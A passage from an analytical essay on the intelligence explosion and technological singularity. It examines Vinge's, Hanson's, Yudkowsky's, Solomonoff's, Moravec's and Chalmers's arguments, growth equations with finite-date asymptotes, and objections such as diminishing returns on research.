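Finney answered that computers might still make up too little of the world's total brainpower to have much effect, but that at present rates of growth they would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson replied that the economy might then double about every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. At that rate, the economy would grow 32-fold in a decade. So Hanson, the sceptic in this exchange, was willing to discuss an enormous acceleration, but doubted that growth would be even faster.

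Hanson also criticised a calculation by Yudkowsky, which resembles Solomonoff's series of ever-shorter doublings. He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. But he objected that if more minds meant faster doublings, the tripling of the world's population since 1930 should have shortened the doubling time of computer hardware to match, and it had not. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation to illustrate feedback, not as a technical argument.

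Vinge never answered Hanson with an analysis of his own. He divided the possibilities into no Singularity, a "soft takeoff" and a "hard takeoff". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) later explained that a soft takeoff takes years, while a hard one might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. In September 1998 he rated a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. The second most likely, he thought, was a future in which the Singularity never happens because people never learn to manage the complexity of their software. Hanson gave up and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

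The complaint was fair. Few people would deny that superhuman minds would bring big changes, but Vinge's claim about how fast those changes would come needed support, and he had offered only the analogy.

### How the Singularity could fail to happen

In his 1993 essay, Vinge had described a future without a Singularity. At the 1992 workshop, a minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than researchers generally believed. If so, the computers of the day might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Another minority thought the largest machines were at most a thousand times less powerful.

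If hardware kept improving, even the larger gap would only delay the Singularity. At one doubling every two years, computers would close a thousandfold gap in 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66, or by around 2058. For the Singularity never to happen, hardware performance also has to level off. Vinge suggested that it might begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the complex design work that each new generation of hardware requires. If machines as capable as the brain are a long way off, people have to do the hardest design work themselves, and it may eventually become too complicated for them.

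The result would be very powerful hardware that nobody could improve further, and nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge thought people would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

By 1998 Vinge thought the most likely barrier to the Singularity was software. He proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's effectiveness. If hardware improves from a million to a billion on some scale, the base-ten logarithm rises from 6 to 9, so hardware that is a thousand times better makes the best possible software only 50% more effective. Vinge did not claim the rule was true, and he admitted he had not said how to measure software's effectiveness.

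Vinge suggested a way to tell which future was coming. If programmers went on building systems by deterministic software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If the most powerful computers began to get results by unpredictable methods more like those of biology, the Singularity was probably on its way. By this test, the neural networks of the 2020s count in favour of the Singularity, since developers train them on examples rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. But Vinge himself said the test was a guess from intuition, and an unpredictable system may still be unable to design a better one.

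In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined a history in which programmers never learn how to "do the software". Projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until the only option is to abandon them. Customers then lose interest in advanced chips that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers improve them more slowly. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, fails even though no physical barrier may be in sight. Research on the underlying materials stagnates too, partly because scientists no longer get new generations of computers to help them. Data storage, which has a simple, regular structure, is among the last things to stop improving.

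This reverses the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion. Poor software weakens demand for better chips, and the lack of better chips holds back research that might have improved them. In 1993 Vinge had expected the stall to begin with hardware designers, but in this scenario it begins with their customers. He called the period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

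Vinge sketched three futures that might follow. In one, the nuclear powers return to threatening each other with mutual destruction. In another, a smaller population enjoys a high standard of living everywhere and lasts for thousands of years. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He feared that repeated collapse was much more plausible than the long golden age, and he recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth as the best hope of long-term survival.

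Vinge's main forecast was still that the Singularity was "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome". This is narrower than predicting that it will happen, because it leaves out catastrophes, many of which he thought were plausible.

### From science fiction to AI laboratories

The idea first spread among readers of science fiction. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction cites a 1989 story in the magazine *Analog* and a 1994 joke about people who could talk of nothing but the Singularity. A lightly revised copy of Vinge's essay, *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY*, appeared on Moravec's web pages at Carnegie Mellon University, a centre of robotics research. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he predicted a transformation by about 2045. Vinge spoke at an AI conference in 2010 and at Singularity University, a Californian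 teaching organisation, in 2012.

Two of the people Hanson had invited in 1998 helped bring the argument to founders and funders of AI companies. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Two founders of the AI company DeepMind met the investor Peter Thiel through the institute's 2010 conference, and he became one of their first backers. In 2014, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a study of the intelligence explosion and its dangers. Elon Musk recommended the book that summer and helped found OpenAI the following year.

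## Does the argument need progress to become infinite at a finite date?

Good predicted progress far faster than any before it, and Vinge predicted minds greater than human ones, but neither prediction needs anything to become infinite. Several writers have, however, published formulas in which computing power or knowledge reaches infinity on a particular date, called a finite-date asymptote. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. One was infinite progress, which he said few people, if any, considered plausible. He regretted that the name had led readers to assume a mathematical infinity and then dismiss the idea as unphysical.

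The formulas are still useful, because anyone who writes one down has to state what they assume about the cost or speed of computing.

### Doublings that take half as long each time

Yudkowsky gave the simplest derivation in *Staring into the Singularity*, a 1996 online essay. Papworth (2005) quotes its opening lines in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. In them, Yudkowsky starts with the rule of thumb that computing speed doubles every two years. He amends this first to every two years *of work*, and then to every two *subjective* years of work, meaning two years as the researcher experiences them.

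The amendments make a difference only once the researchers are programs of human ability, running on the computers they improve. From then on each wait is half the one before, as in the series that Ord took from Solomonoff. Call the total *T*:

T = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

Halving every term gives T/2 = 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is the original series without its first term, 2. So T = T/2 + 2, which gives T = 4.

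Infinitely many doublings have to fit into those four years, so the later ones are very short. The twenty-first would take about a minute. In that minute the machines would have to design a computer twice as fast, manufacture it and move themselves onto it.

The series determines how long the countdown lasts but not when it starts. In the version of the essay that Papworth copied, the figures for computers and brains match in 2021. In the version that Hanson quoted in the 1998 debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998), computers reach human equivalence around 2035. The estimates differ by fourteen years, more than three times the length of the countdown.

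Hanson (1996) had objected as soon as he saw the argument. He replied in an email of 17 November 1996 that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the rule about subjective years. The second objection is more damaging, because the two-year doubling reflected what human engineers achieved while they also waited for factories, equipment and money. Faster engineers would not make any of those arrive sooner. The next day another member of the list, Leitl (1996), denied that computer power was still doubling every two years, and pointed out that the speed at which computers moved data to and from memory was hardly rising.

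By 1998 Yudkowsky had stopped defending the calculation as a forecast. In his reply to Hanson, he wrote that it "does not describe a plausible situation", because nothing justified extending the doublings for ever or assuming that AI systems would have exactly the abilities of human researchers (Yudkowsky 1998). He still called it pessimistic, because it counted only faster thinking and left out better thinking. These two positions are compatible for the first few doublings, when cleverer machines might well beat the schedule, but not for the infinity, which requires the doublings to continue for ever.

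### The growth equation

The halving series is one case of a more general rule. Let *I* be the level of machine intelligence, on whatever scale one likes, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = k × I^(1+a)

Here *k* sets the initial pace, and *a* determines how the pace changes as *I* rises. Growth is exponential if *a* is zero, hyperbolic if *a* is positive, and slowing if *a* is negative.

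To solve the equation, divide both sides by I^(1+a) and integrate. With I₀ as the starting level, the result for any *a* other than zero is

1/I^a = 1/I₀^a − a × k × t

For positive *a*, the right-hand side starts above zero and falls in a straight line as time passes. A falling straight line has to reach zero, and when 1/I^a reaches zero, *I* is infinite. This happens at

t = 1/(a × k × I₀^a)

The table shows how *I* grows from a starting value of 1 when *k* is 0.35 a year. At that rate, *I* doubles about every two years if growth is exponential.

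| Time | a = 0 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 years | 5.8 | 6.8 | 64 |
| 10 years | 33 | 74 | past the asymptote |
| 20 years | 1,097 | about 169,000 | past the asymptote |
| Date of infinity | never | 28.6 years | 5.7 years |

After two years the three columns are so close that ordinary measurement error would make them hard to tell apart in real data, yet one reaches infinity less than four years later and another never does. The date is also very sensitive to *a*. A researcher who estimated *a* at 0.1, give or take 0.1, could conclude only that progress would become infinite in 14 years or more, or never.

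Each doubling takes 2^(−a) times as long as the one before. In Yudkowsky's series *a* is 1, so each doubling takes half as long. Even when *a* is 0.1 and each doubling takes 93% as long, the times add up to a finite total.

Moravec, whose hardware estimates Vinge had used, worked through the same equation in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, which makes *a* equal to 1/n, and found that a quantity starting at 1 reaches infinity at time *n*. An exponent of 2 gives infinity at time 1, and an exponent of 1.1 at time 10. He had been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to reach infinity in a finite time, and now found that any exponent above 1 is enough.

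He then looked for growth that was faster than exponential but had no asymptote. If the growth rate is x × (1 + log x), the solution is a double exponential, e^(e^t − 1), which is finite at every date. A quantity that starts at 1 reaches about 5.6, 600, 194 million and 2 × 10²³ after one, two, three and four units of time. If the bracket is squared, the solution again becomes infinite at a finite date.

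The argument does not need progress to become infinite at a finite date, and Moravec's double exponential is the best short demonstration of this. The curve has no asymptote, but that would not matter to anyone who lived through those four units of time. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", the version of the Singularity that reached the largest public, is similar. As Sandberg sets it out, the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, which also never produces an infinity at a finite date.

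### What Solomonoff and Moravec assumed about computing

Ord's retelling simplifies Solomonoff's argument. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff started from the cost of computing rather than its speed. He assumed that this cost halved every four years thanks to a community of at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers. Once a machine could do computer science as well as a person, anyone with money could enlarge that community.

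He used two equations. Let *c* be the size of the community, human and artificial together, with the human part counted as 1. Let *x* be the amount of computing a dollar buys, which starts at 1.

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The first equation describes a steady budget, *R*, which buys more artificial researchers each year as computing gets cheaper. The second makes the fall in cost proportional to the number of researchers. *A* is 0.173, so that the human community alone would double *x* every four years. A community twice as large would double it every two. Together the equations give

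dc/dt = A × (c² − 1)/2 + R

When *c* is large, its growth depends on c², which is the general equation with *a* equal to 1. So *c* reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive budget. If a year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, this takes 4.62 years. A tenth of that budget takes 11.11 years, and a hundredth takes 21.51. These are Solomonoff's printed figures, but his equation gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling costs soon matter more than the budget.

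To get a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the price kept halving, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025, and someone who then spent $10 million a year would reach the "infinity point" about 11 years later, in 2036. Ordinary exponential progress in hardware accounts for the first 40 of the 51 years from 1985 to 2036, and the feedback for only the last 11.

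Like Ord, Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations were breaking down, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. But even that prediction requires very rapid change near the end. In his equation, the community takes about 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold. It then grows from tenfold to a hundredfold in about a year, while the time costs take to halve drops from five months to two weeks, a pace that chip factories would have to match. Solomonoff saw that his critical assumption was that costs would keep falling, and he admitted to relying on "a faith based on performance of the past" for technologies that nobody had yet discovered.

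He also had two afterthoughts, which he expected to partly cancel each other out. The hardware for one human-level machine might cost three to ten times as much as he had guessed. But a machine might match the community with less than the capacity of ten thousand people, because its parts could share ideas in far more detail than scientists can by talking.

Moravec's first attempt was about knowledge. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each equal addition to the world's knowledge, *W*, multiplies the speed of computers, *V*, by the same factor, so that V = e^W. He considered three cases:

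- If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, *W* rises in a straight line and *V* grows exponentially, as in Moore's law.
- If only computers add to it, at a rate proportional to their speed, then V = −1/t. Counting time as negative before the event, speed is 1 at one unit before, 10 at a tenth of a unit before, and infinite at time zero.
- If people keep working and computers gradually overtake them, growth looks like the first case at first and like the second at the end.

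Moravec considered the last case the most realistic of the three. If he was right, a long record of steady exponential progress in hardware would not be evidence for or against an asymptote, because the first and last cases both produce such a record.

He thought the assumption behind all three was "surely too optimistic". It would hold if every innovation multiplied the effect of every other, as when a better sorting method runs on a better chip. In practice, new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more knowledge can take more computing. So he tried a weaker assumption, that the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, which makes total computing power grow as the square of knowledge. Knowledge still became infinite at a finite date. The infinity disappeared only when total computing power was proportional to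 knowledge, which gives exponential growth.

In Moravec's equations, progress therefore becomes infinite at a finite date however strong or weak the feedback is, as long as *a* stays above zero. This result is not very impressive, because every version assumes that computers turn their speed into knowledge, and that knowledge improves computers, without delay. Moravec also scaled his quantities to avoid constants, so his equations contain no years or dollars and can't be used to predict a date.

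### Was the asymptote central to Vinge?

People often describe Vinge's Singularity as the point where a curve of progress becomes vertical. Some of his writing supports this description. His phrase "still-shorter time scale" suggests ever-shorter intervals, and "singularity" can mean a point where a function goes to infinity. In the 1993 essay, Vinge also compared the approach of the Singularity to a shock wave, which moves closer "as we accelerate through the critical speed".

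His fiction has the same pattern. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people emerge from "bobbles", devices that isolated them from the passage of time, to find that the rest of humanity has vanished. According to a summary by the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking, the characters work out that technology had been accelerating itself just before the disappearance. Innovations that used to take years were taking months and then days, and then the record stopped. A plot of those intervals would look very like a hyperbola.

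In the novel, the record stopped because everybody had gone, and no quantity in the plot reaches infinity. The characters call the event a singularity because it is "a place where extrapolation breaks down", after which people would need models beyond their intelligence. The SF Encyclopedia notes that the characters skip over the period in which the book implies the event took place, so neither they nor the reader sees it. A writer for the magazine Reactor, who read the novel in 1987, remembered the idea as progress that would spiral so fast that "something incomprehensible would happen".

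Two of Vinge's other stories depend even less on a growth curve. In his 2005 talk, he described "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) as the story of a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, and gave *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) as an example of a future in which software never improves enough for a Singularity to occur.

The phrase "exponential runaway" in Vinge's 1993 essay is weak evidence against the asymptote. An exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date, but Vinge may have meant only "very fast".

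"Still-shorter" doesn't imply an infinity either. Suppose successive generations of machines took 24, 18, 16, 15 and 14.4 months, with the *n*th taking 12 + 12/n months. Each generation would take less time than the last, as Vinge said, but none would take less than a year. If each were twice as capable as the one before, progress would approach ordinary exponential growth.

Vinge's definition of the Singularity in terms of superhuman intelligence matters more, although in the same essay he also called the "intellectual runaway" its essence. Some of his routes to superhuman intelligence don't need a runaway. If biologists improved the human brain once and then stopped, superhuman minds would exist and people could still find their world unpredictable. Vinge also didn't think the change had to happen at a single moment. In 2005 he allowed that people might disagree about when a soft takeoff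 began and ended. In 1993 he had asked what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, *after* the event, which can't be worked out from a formula whose curve ends at an asymptote.

The clearest evidence comes from Vinge's 2005 talk, in which he explained why he chose the word "singularity". He said that in mathematics a singularity is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and that in physics it is a place where the rules profoundly change. His reading list included an article by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette that fitted a finite-date asymptote to world population and economic data. Vinge commented that Johansen and Sornette were coming upon strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction". He would hardly have written that if his own argument had been based on their curve.

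Acceleration was central to Vinge's forecast of what would follow the first superhuman minds, but the asymptote was not central to his argument, and the equations named after his Singularity are Moravec's. His range of 2005 to 2030 estimates when superhuman minds would first appear. Proving that nothing can become infinite would not change that estimate. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) rejected the Singularity without relying on the infinity, presenting it as the result of following exponential growth to its conclusion.

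### What happens when the intervals stop shrinking

Even a short minimum time for each doubling removes the infinity. Suppose no doubling in Yudkowsky's series can take less than three months, perhaps because a training run takes that long or a factory can't deliver new equipment any sooner. The first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, giving a 16-fold gain by month 45. The fifth takes three months instead of six weeks and finishes at month 48.

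Month 48 is when the frictionless formula reaches infinity. With the three-month minimum, the gain at that point is 32-fold.

Shortening the minimum helps surprisingly little. With a minimum of six weeks, the gain by month 48 is 64-fold, and each further halving of the minimum only doubles it. A millionfold gain by then would require a minimum of about four minutes.

With this friction, progress never becomes infinite, but after month 48 the total still doubles every three months, which is a 16-fold gain every year. It reaches 512-fold by month 60 and 8,192-fold by month 72. If computers had doubled in speed every two years, as in Yudkowsky's starting rule, the 8,192-fold gain would have taken 26 years rather than six.

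The growth equation can include the same minimum. Dividing the right-hand side by 1 + b × I^a makes almost no difference while *I* is small. When *I* is large, the powers of *a* cancel and the rate becomes (k/b) × I, which gives exponential growth. With *k* at 0.35 and *b* at 0.1, the doubling time never falls below about two and a half months. The original equation would still fit the early data very well, but it would wrongly predict that progress becomes infinite at a finite date.

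A minimum interval turns hyperbolic growth into exponential growth, while a ceiling eventually ends growth. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* is a recent model of software improving on existing hardware. In the model, returns worsen and progress slows as the software nears the limits of its efficiency. A physical ceiling on computing would slow progress similarly.

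Sandberg quotes growth economists who regard infinite knowledge in finite time as impossible and therefore reject any equation that produces it. They also reject equations in which knowledge starts from nothing at a finite date in the past. That leaves only exponential growth, where *a* is exactly zero. Sandberg replies that people can use an equation for a limited period without believing it holds forever. This seems right, because the years before an equation fails may be the ones people want to know about.

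### The infinite population of November 2026

The best-known failure of a finite-date asymptote concerns people rather than computers. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They fitted a curve to estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years:

population = 179 billion/(2026.87 − year)^0.99

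The bracket is the number of years left before the date in the title. On that date it reaches zero and the formula gives an infinite population. In the growth equation, *a* is about 1.01, so the curve behaves almost exactly like Yudkowsky's series, and the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left halves.

| Start of year | Formula | Actual population, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
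| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 8 billion |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 8 billion |

For forty years the formula did quite well. Then its error grew very quickly, as it must with a hyperbola when the real quantity doesn't rise as steeply. Its failure at some point was predictable without the data, because in the last year before the asymptote the population would have to double in about six months, which is less than the nine months of a human pregnancy.

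A reasonable theory supported curves of this kind. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which a larger population includes more talented people, who improve technology faster. Better technology then feeds more people, because the model fixes output per person at subsistence level. Population therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own square and becomes infinite at a finite date. The theory fitted much of history, but it depended on people turning extra output into extra children. In the second half of the twentieth century, technology kept improving, but people increasingly had smaller families and became richer instead.

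The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen dates population growth's departure from the hyperbola to the 1970s. He argues that acceleration can continue anyway, since parents who have fewer children invest more in each, and technology can replace population as the main driver. He may be right, but this makes the theory harder to test, because a failed forecast about population can be replaced with a forecast about something else.

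An intelligence explosion depends on a similar link, in which better machines lead to still better successors. The population record shows that such a link can hold for centuries and then weaken within a generation. That doesn't mean the earlier acceleration was an illusion, or that growth must slow gently once it stops being hyperbolic. In 1979 the political scientist Rein Taagepera built a model in which population, technology and resources limit one another. Growth in the model never becomes infinite, but it can switch from one kind to another very quickly (Sandberg).

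### A jump to a faster exponential

Hanson's alternative keeps the enormous acceleration but has no asymptote. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he divided the human past into periods of roughly steady exponential growth, separated by fairly sudden jumps.

| Period | Time for the population or economy to double | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
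| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

For the first two periods, Hanson measured the number of hunter-gatherers and farmers, and for the last few thousand years he also used estimates of world output. Each jump took much less time than a single doubling had taken before it. If a third jump followed the pattern, growth would speed up by another 60 to 250 times. Hanson wrote that the world economy would then double in "somewhere from a week to a month". His figures give a slower result. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months.

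Even at the slower figure, a doubling every three months, the economy would grow 16-fold in a year, the same pace as in the example with the three-month minimum. Hanson thought that if the jump were about as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, in proportion to the growth rates involved, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs. It might then grow a millionfold within two more years.

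Hanson's argument doesn't require machines to become steadily more intelligent, either. He argued that the one permanent shortage in the economy is human time and attention, and that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly on wages. If machines could merely match people at most mental work, employers could produce new workers far faster than parents can raise them, and the cost of those workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing. A larger and faster-growing economy would also put more effort into improving computers. Hanson expected the machines to be detailed copies of human brains, but the argument applies to any machine that can replace human labour cheaply.

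Unlike Good's argument, Hanson's needs only one level of ability, provided that it is cheap to copy.

The same history can fit either a single hyperbola or a series of exponentials. While growth is switching from a slow exponential to a fast one, the doubling time keeps falling, so the curve looks hyperbolic. After the switch, the doubling time would level off in Hanson's series of exponentials but keep falling on a hyperbola. The recent data favour Hanson, who cites the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures as showing fairly steady growth in world output from 1950 to 2003.

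Hanson's forecast of another jump is much weaker than his account of the past. It relies on two transitions, one of which happened about ten thousand years ago and left no economic statistics. He also noticed that the economy had doubled nine times in the first period, seven in the second and ten so far in the third, and suggested that a new jump might be overdue. With so few periods, the similarity of these counts could easily be a coincidence, and Hanson wrote that it would be foolish to expect all the patterns to continue.

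## Does a cleverer designer keep producing a cleverer successor?

Good's argument depends on each gain in intelligence bringing a large enough gain in the ability to design intelligence. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated this requirement as an explicit premise. Economists have since replaced it with a number they can try to estimate. Some plausible values imply that progress would accelerate, and others imply that it would slow down.

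### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers divided the argument into three steps. First, people will build AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI will then lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and AI+ will lead to AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. In his argument, each step happens unless something prevents it, such as a war or a decision not to build the machines.

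The step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good. Suppose a human designer builds the best machine she can, and it is 10% more intelligent than she is. Chalmers assumed that the machine is then at least 10% better than she is at designing machines, an assumption he called a "proportionality thesis". The best machine it can design will therefore be at least 10% more intelligent than the first, which was the best she could design. The same reasoning applies to every later generation.

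If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence reaches 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. Chalmers pointed out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of machine, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

He also described how the thesis might fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total gain of only about 21%. As with the shrinking gains in Good's argument, the speed of the decline matters. If each percentage gain is 99% of the one before, intelligence can rise to about 17,000 times its starting level, reaching 100 times after about 65 generations. So the thesis can be slightly false without much effect on the conclusion.

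Another difficulty is that the thesis depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If successive machines score 10, 100 and 1,000, each is ten times as intelligent as the last. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 1, 2 and 3, and the proportional gains shrink. Chalmers replied that the scale must agree reasonably well with our intuitive idea of intelligence. He also offered a version that replaces intelligence with some ability, such as programming, that increases the power to create systems with more of that ability. An explosion in programming ability would matter to the rest of the world only if it also improved other abilities, such as solving scientific problems.

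Chalmers gave little positive evidence for the thesis. He compared Alan Turing with an average person and observed that a fairly small difference in ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This shows that a small advantage can have a huge effect on one invention, but it is little evidence about whether the next small advantage will have as large an effect. Turing also built on the work of other mathematicians. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he considered it more likely that people or machines would choose not to continue. He later said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who commented on his paper had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

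Like Good's argument, the thesis also leaves out the time and cost of building each successor.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how large the return would be if AI reinvested its intellectual work. One AI system, or many, would put some of that work into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which would then do more intellectual work.

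Yudkowsky illustrated the importance of small differences with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If the average had been just below 1, the number would have levelled off. The growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and without them the reaction would have died out. If the average had been 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could calculate these figures in advance because he understood uranium. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody has a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a thinking machine.

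He described three possible outcomes. In the "intelligence fizzle", each further gain in performance takes exponentially more work, so the return is only the logarithm of the work. For example, 1,000 units of work return 6.908 units. Adding those to the original 1,000 raises the return only to 6.915, and a third round makes almost no difference. In the "intelligence combustion", machines gradually take over the world's intellectual work, and the economy moves to a faster exponential growth rate, roughly as Hanson expects. In the "intelligence explosion", an AI system gets large returns quickly, without waiting for new chip factories, and outpaces the rest of the economy.

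Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns was human evolution. If each gain in intelligence had required exponentially more natural selection, the later steps should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified". Elapsed time is a poor measure of how strongly natural selection favoured intelligence. Once our ancestors depended on tools and language, cleverness may have become much more valuable, so a harder step could have taken no longer than an easier one. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because only a species whose ancestors completed the steps can notice how quickly they did it. As with Good's evolutionary argument, the record also covers nothing beyond human intelligence.

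Yudkowsky also observed that people have never been able to use their discoveries to improve their own brains. Farmers, scientists and engineers made later generations richer and better informed without giving them larger brains or faster neurons. An AI system might improve its own hardware and algorithms directly. This is a good reason to think that the feedback could be stronger than it has been in human history, but we can't infer from it how much stronger.

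Chess machines provide better data, but the data support opposite readings. Over much of the history of computer chess, each doubling of a program's computing power added a roughly constant number of points to its Elo rating, which is based on game results. Exponential growth in hardware therefore produced linear growth in the rating, which looks like evidence against an intelligence explosion. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten times as many game points as that opponent, and one rated 800 points above should score a hundred times as many. Measured by these odds, the same machines improved exponentially.

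Neither reading settles how much a better machine helps to design its successor. People designed the chess programs of that period, and a program that won more games was no better at writing chess programs.

### Engelbart's tools

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject on their blogs. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the posts, opens with an imaginary company that Hanson called UberTool. The company plans to build tools that improve one another, and to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. Tools often help improve other tools, but he thought bursts of mutual improvement usually ended quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the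 world economy.

Hanson's real example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped, because he thought most tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

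Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because better tools saved his programmers some effort but left their brains unchanged. He stressed "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to produce more. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why AI systems would build on their own successes more than human teams do.

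Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a well-designed loop, run by able people, can produce very little acceleration. But Hanson argued mainly against the idea that one small team could overtake the world. If improvements leak from each company to its rivals, as he expected, a whole industry could accelerate without any company getting far ahead. A company with millions of machine researchers might also make thousands of small improvements by itself, unless those improvements depend on what outside users discover.

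### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader attack in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He disputes the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will accelerate through recursive self-improvement and cause a discontinuity in human history. He gives five reasons for doubt and argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome them.

He begins by arguing that growth that keeps accelerating until machines are far more intelligent than people would be extraordinary, so its defenders need unusually strong evidence. This seems right, and the Turing comparison is nowhere near strong enough. But large accelerations have happened before. On Hanson's figures, economic growth has twice become at least 60 times faster. Someone who predicts many years of acceleration therefore needs stronger evidence than someone who predicts a few doublings.

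Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in fields such as chess, Go and protein folding. The ambiguity of the chess record weakens this argument, because a linear gain on one scale can be an exponential gain on another. But the argument still has some force, because the loop will die out if research ability itself rises only linearly while the computing needed rises exponentially.

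Physical limits must stop any acceleration eventually, but they may be far away. Forethought assumes in its model that, once machines have fully automated AI research, software can become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it gets close to its limits. Even the lower figure allows about 20 doublings. These figures are informed guesses, since nobody has found a way to measure how far away the limits are.

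A more immediate problem is that one slow part of a process can hold back the rest, as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates how severe this might be when AI systems can do some research tasks but not others. Human researchers can then concentrate on the tasks that remain. In his model, the most that unlimited machine labour can multiply research output is

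1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI systems can do, and σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. Research output can then rise at most about sixfold if machines can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if they can do 90%. The remaining tasks always limit output, but the limit rises steeply as machines learn to do more of them, and whether it rises fast enough is an empirical question.

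Thorstad's remaining objection is that good ideas become harder to find. It has the most evidence behind it.

### Harder ideas and rising effort

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. They divided research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. They then divided each field's growth rate by that number to find the growth per effective researcher.

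The best-known result in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is that doubling the number of components on a computer chip about every two years took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The paper also found that research effort across the American economy would have to double about every 13 years to keep income per person growing steadily.

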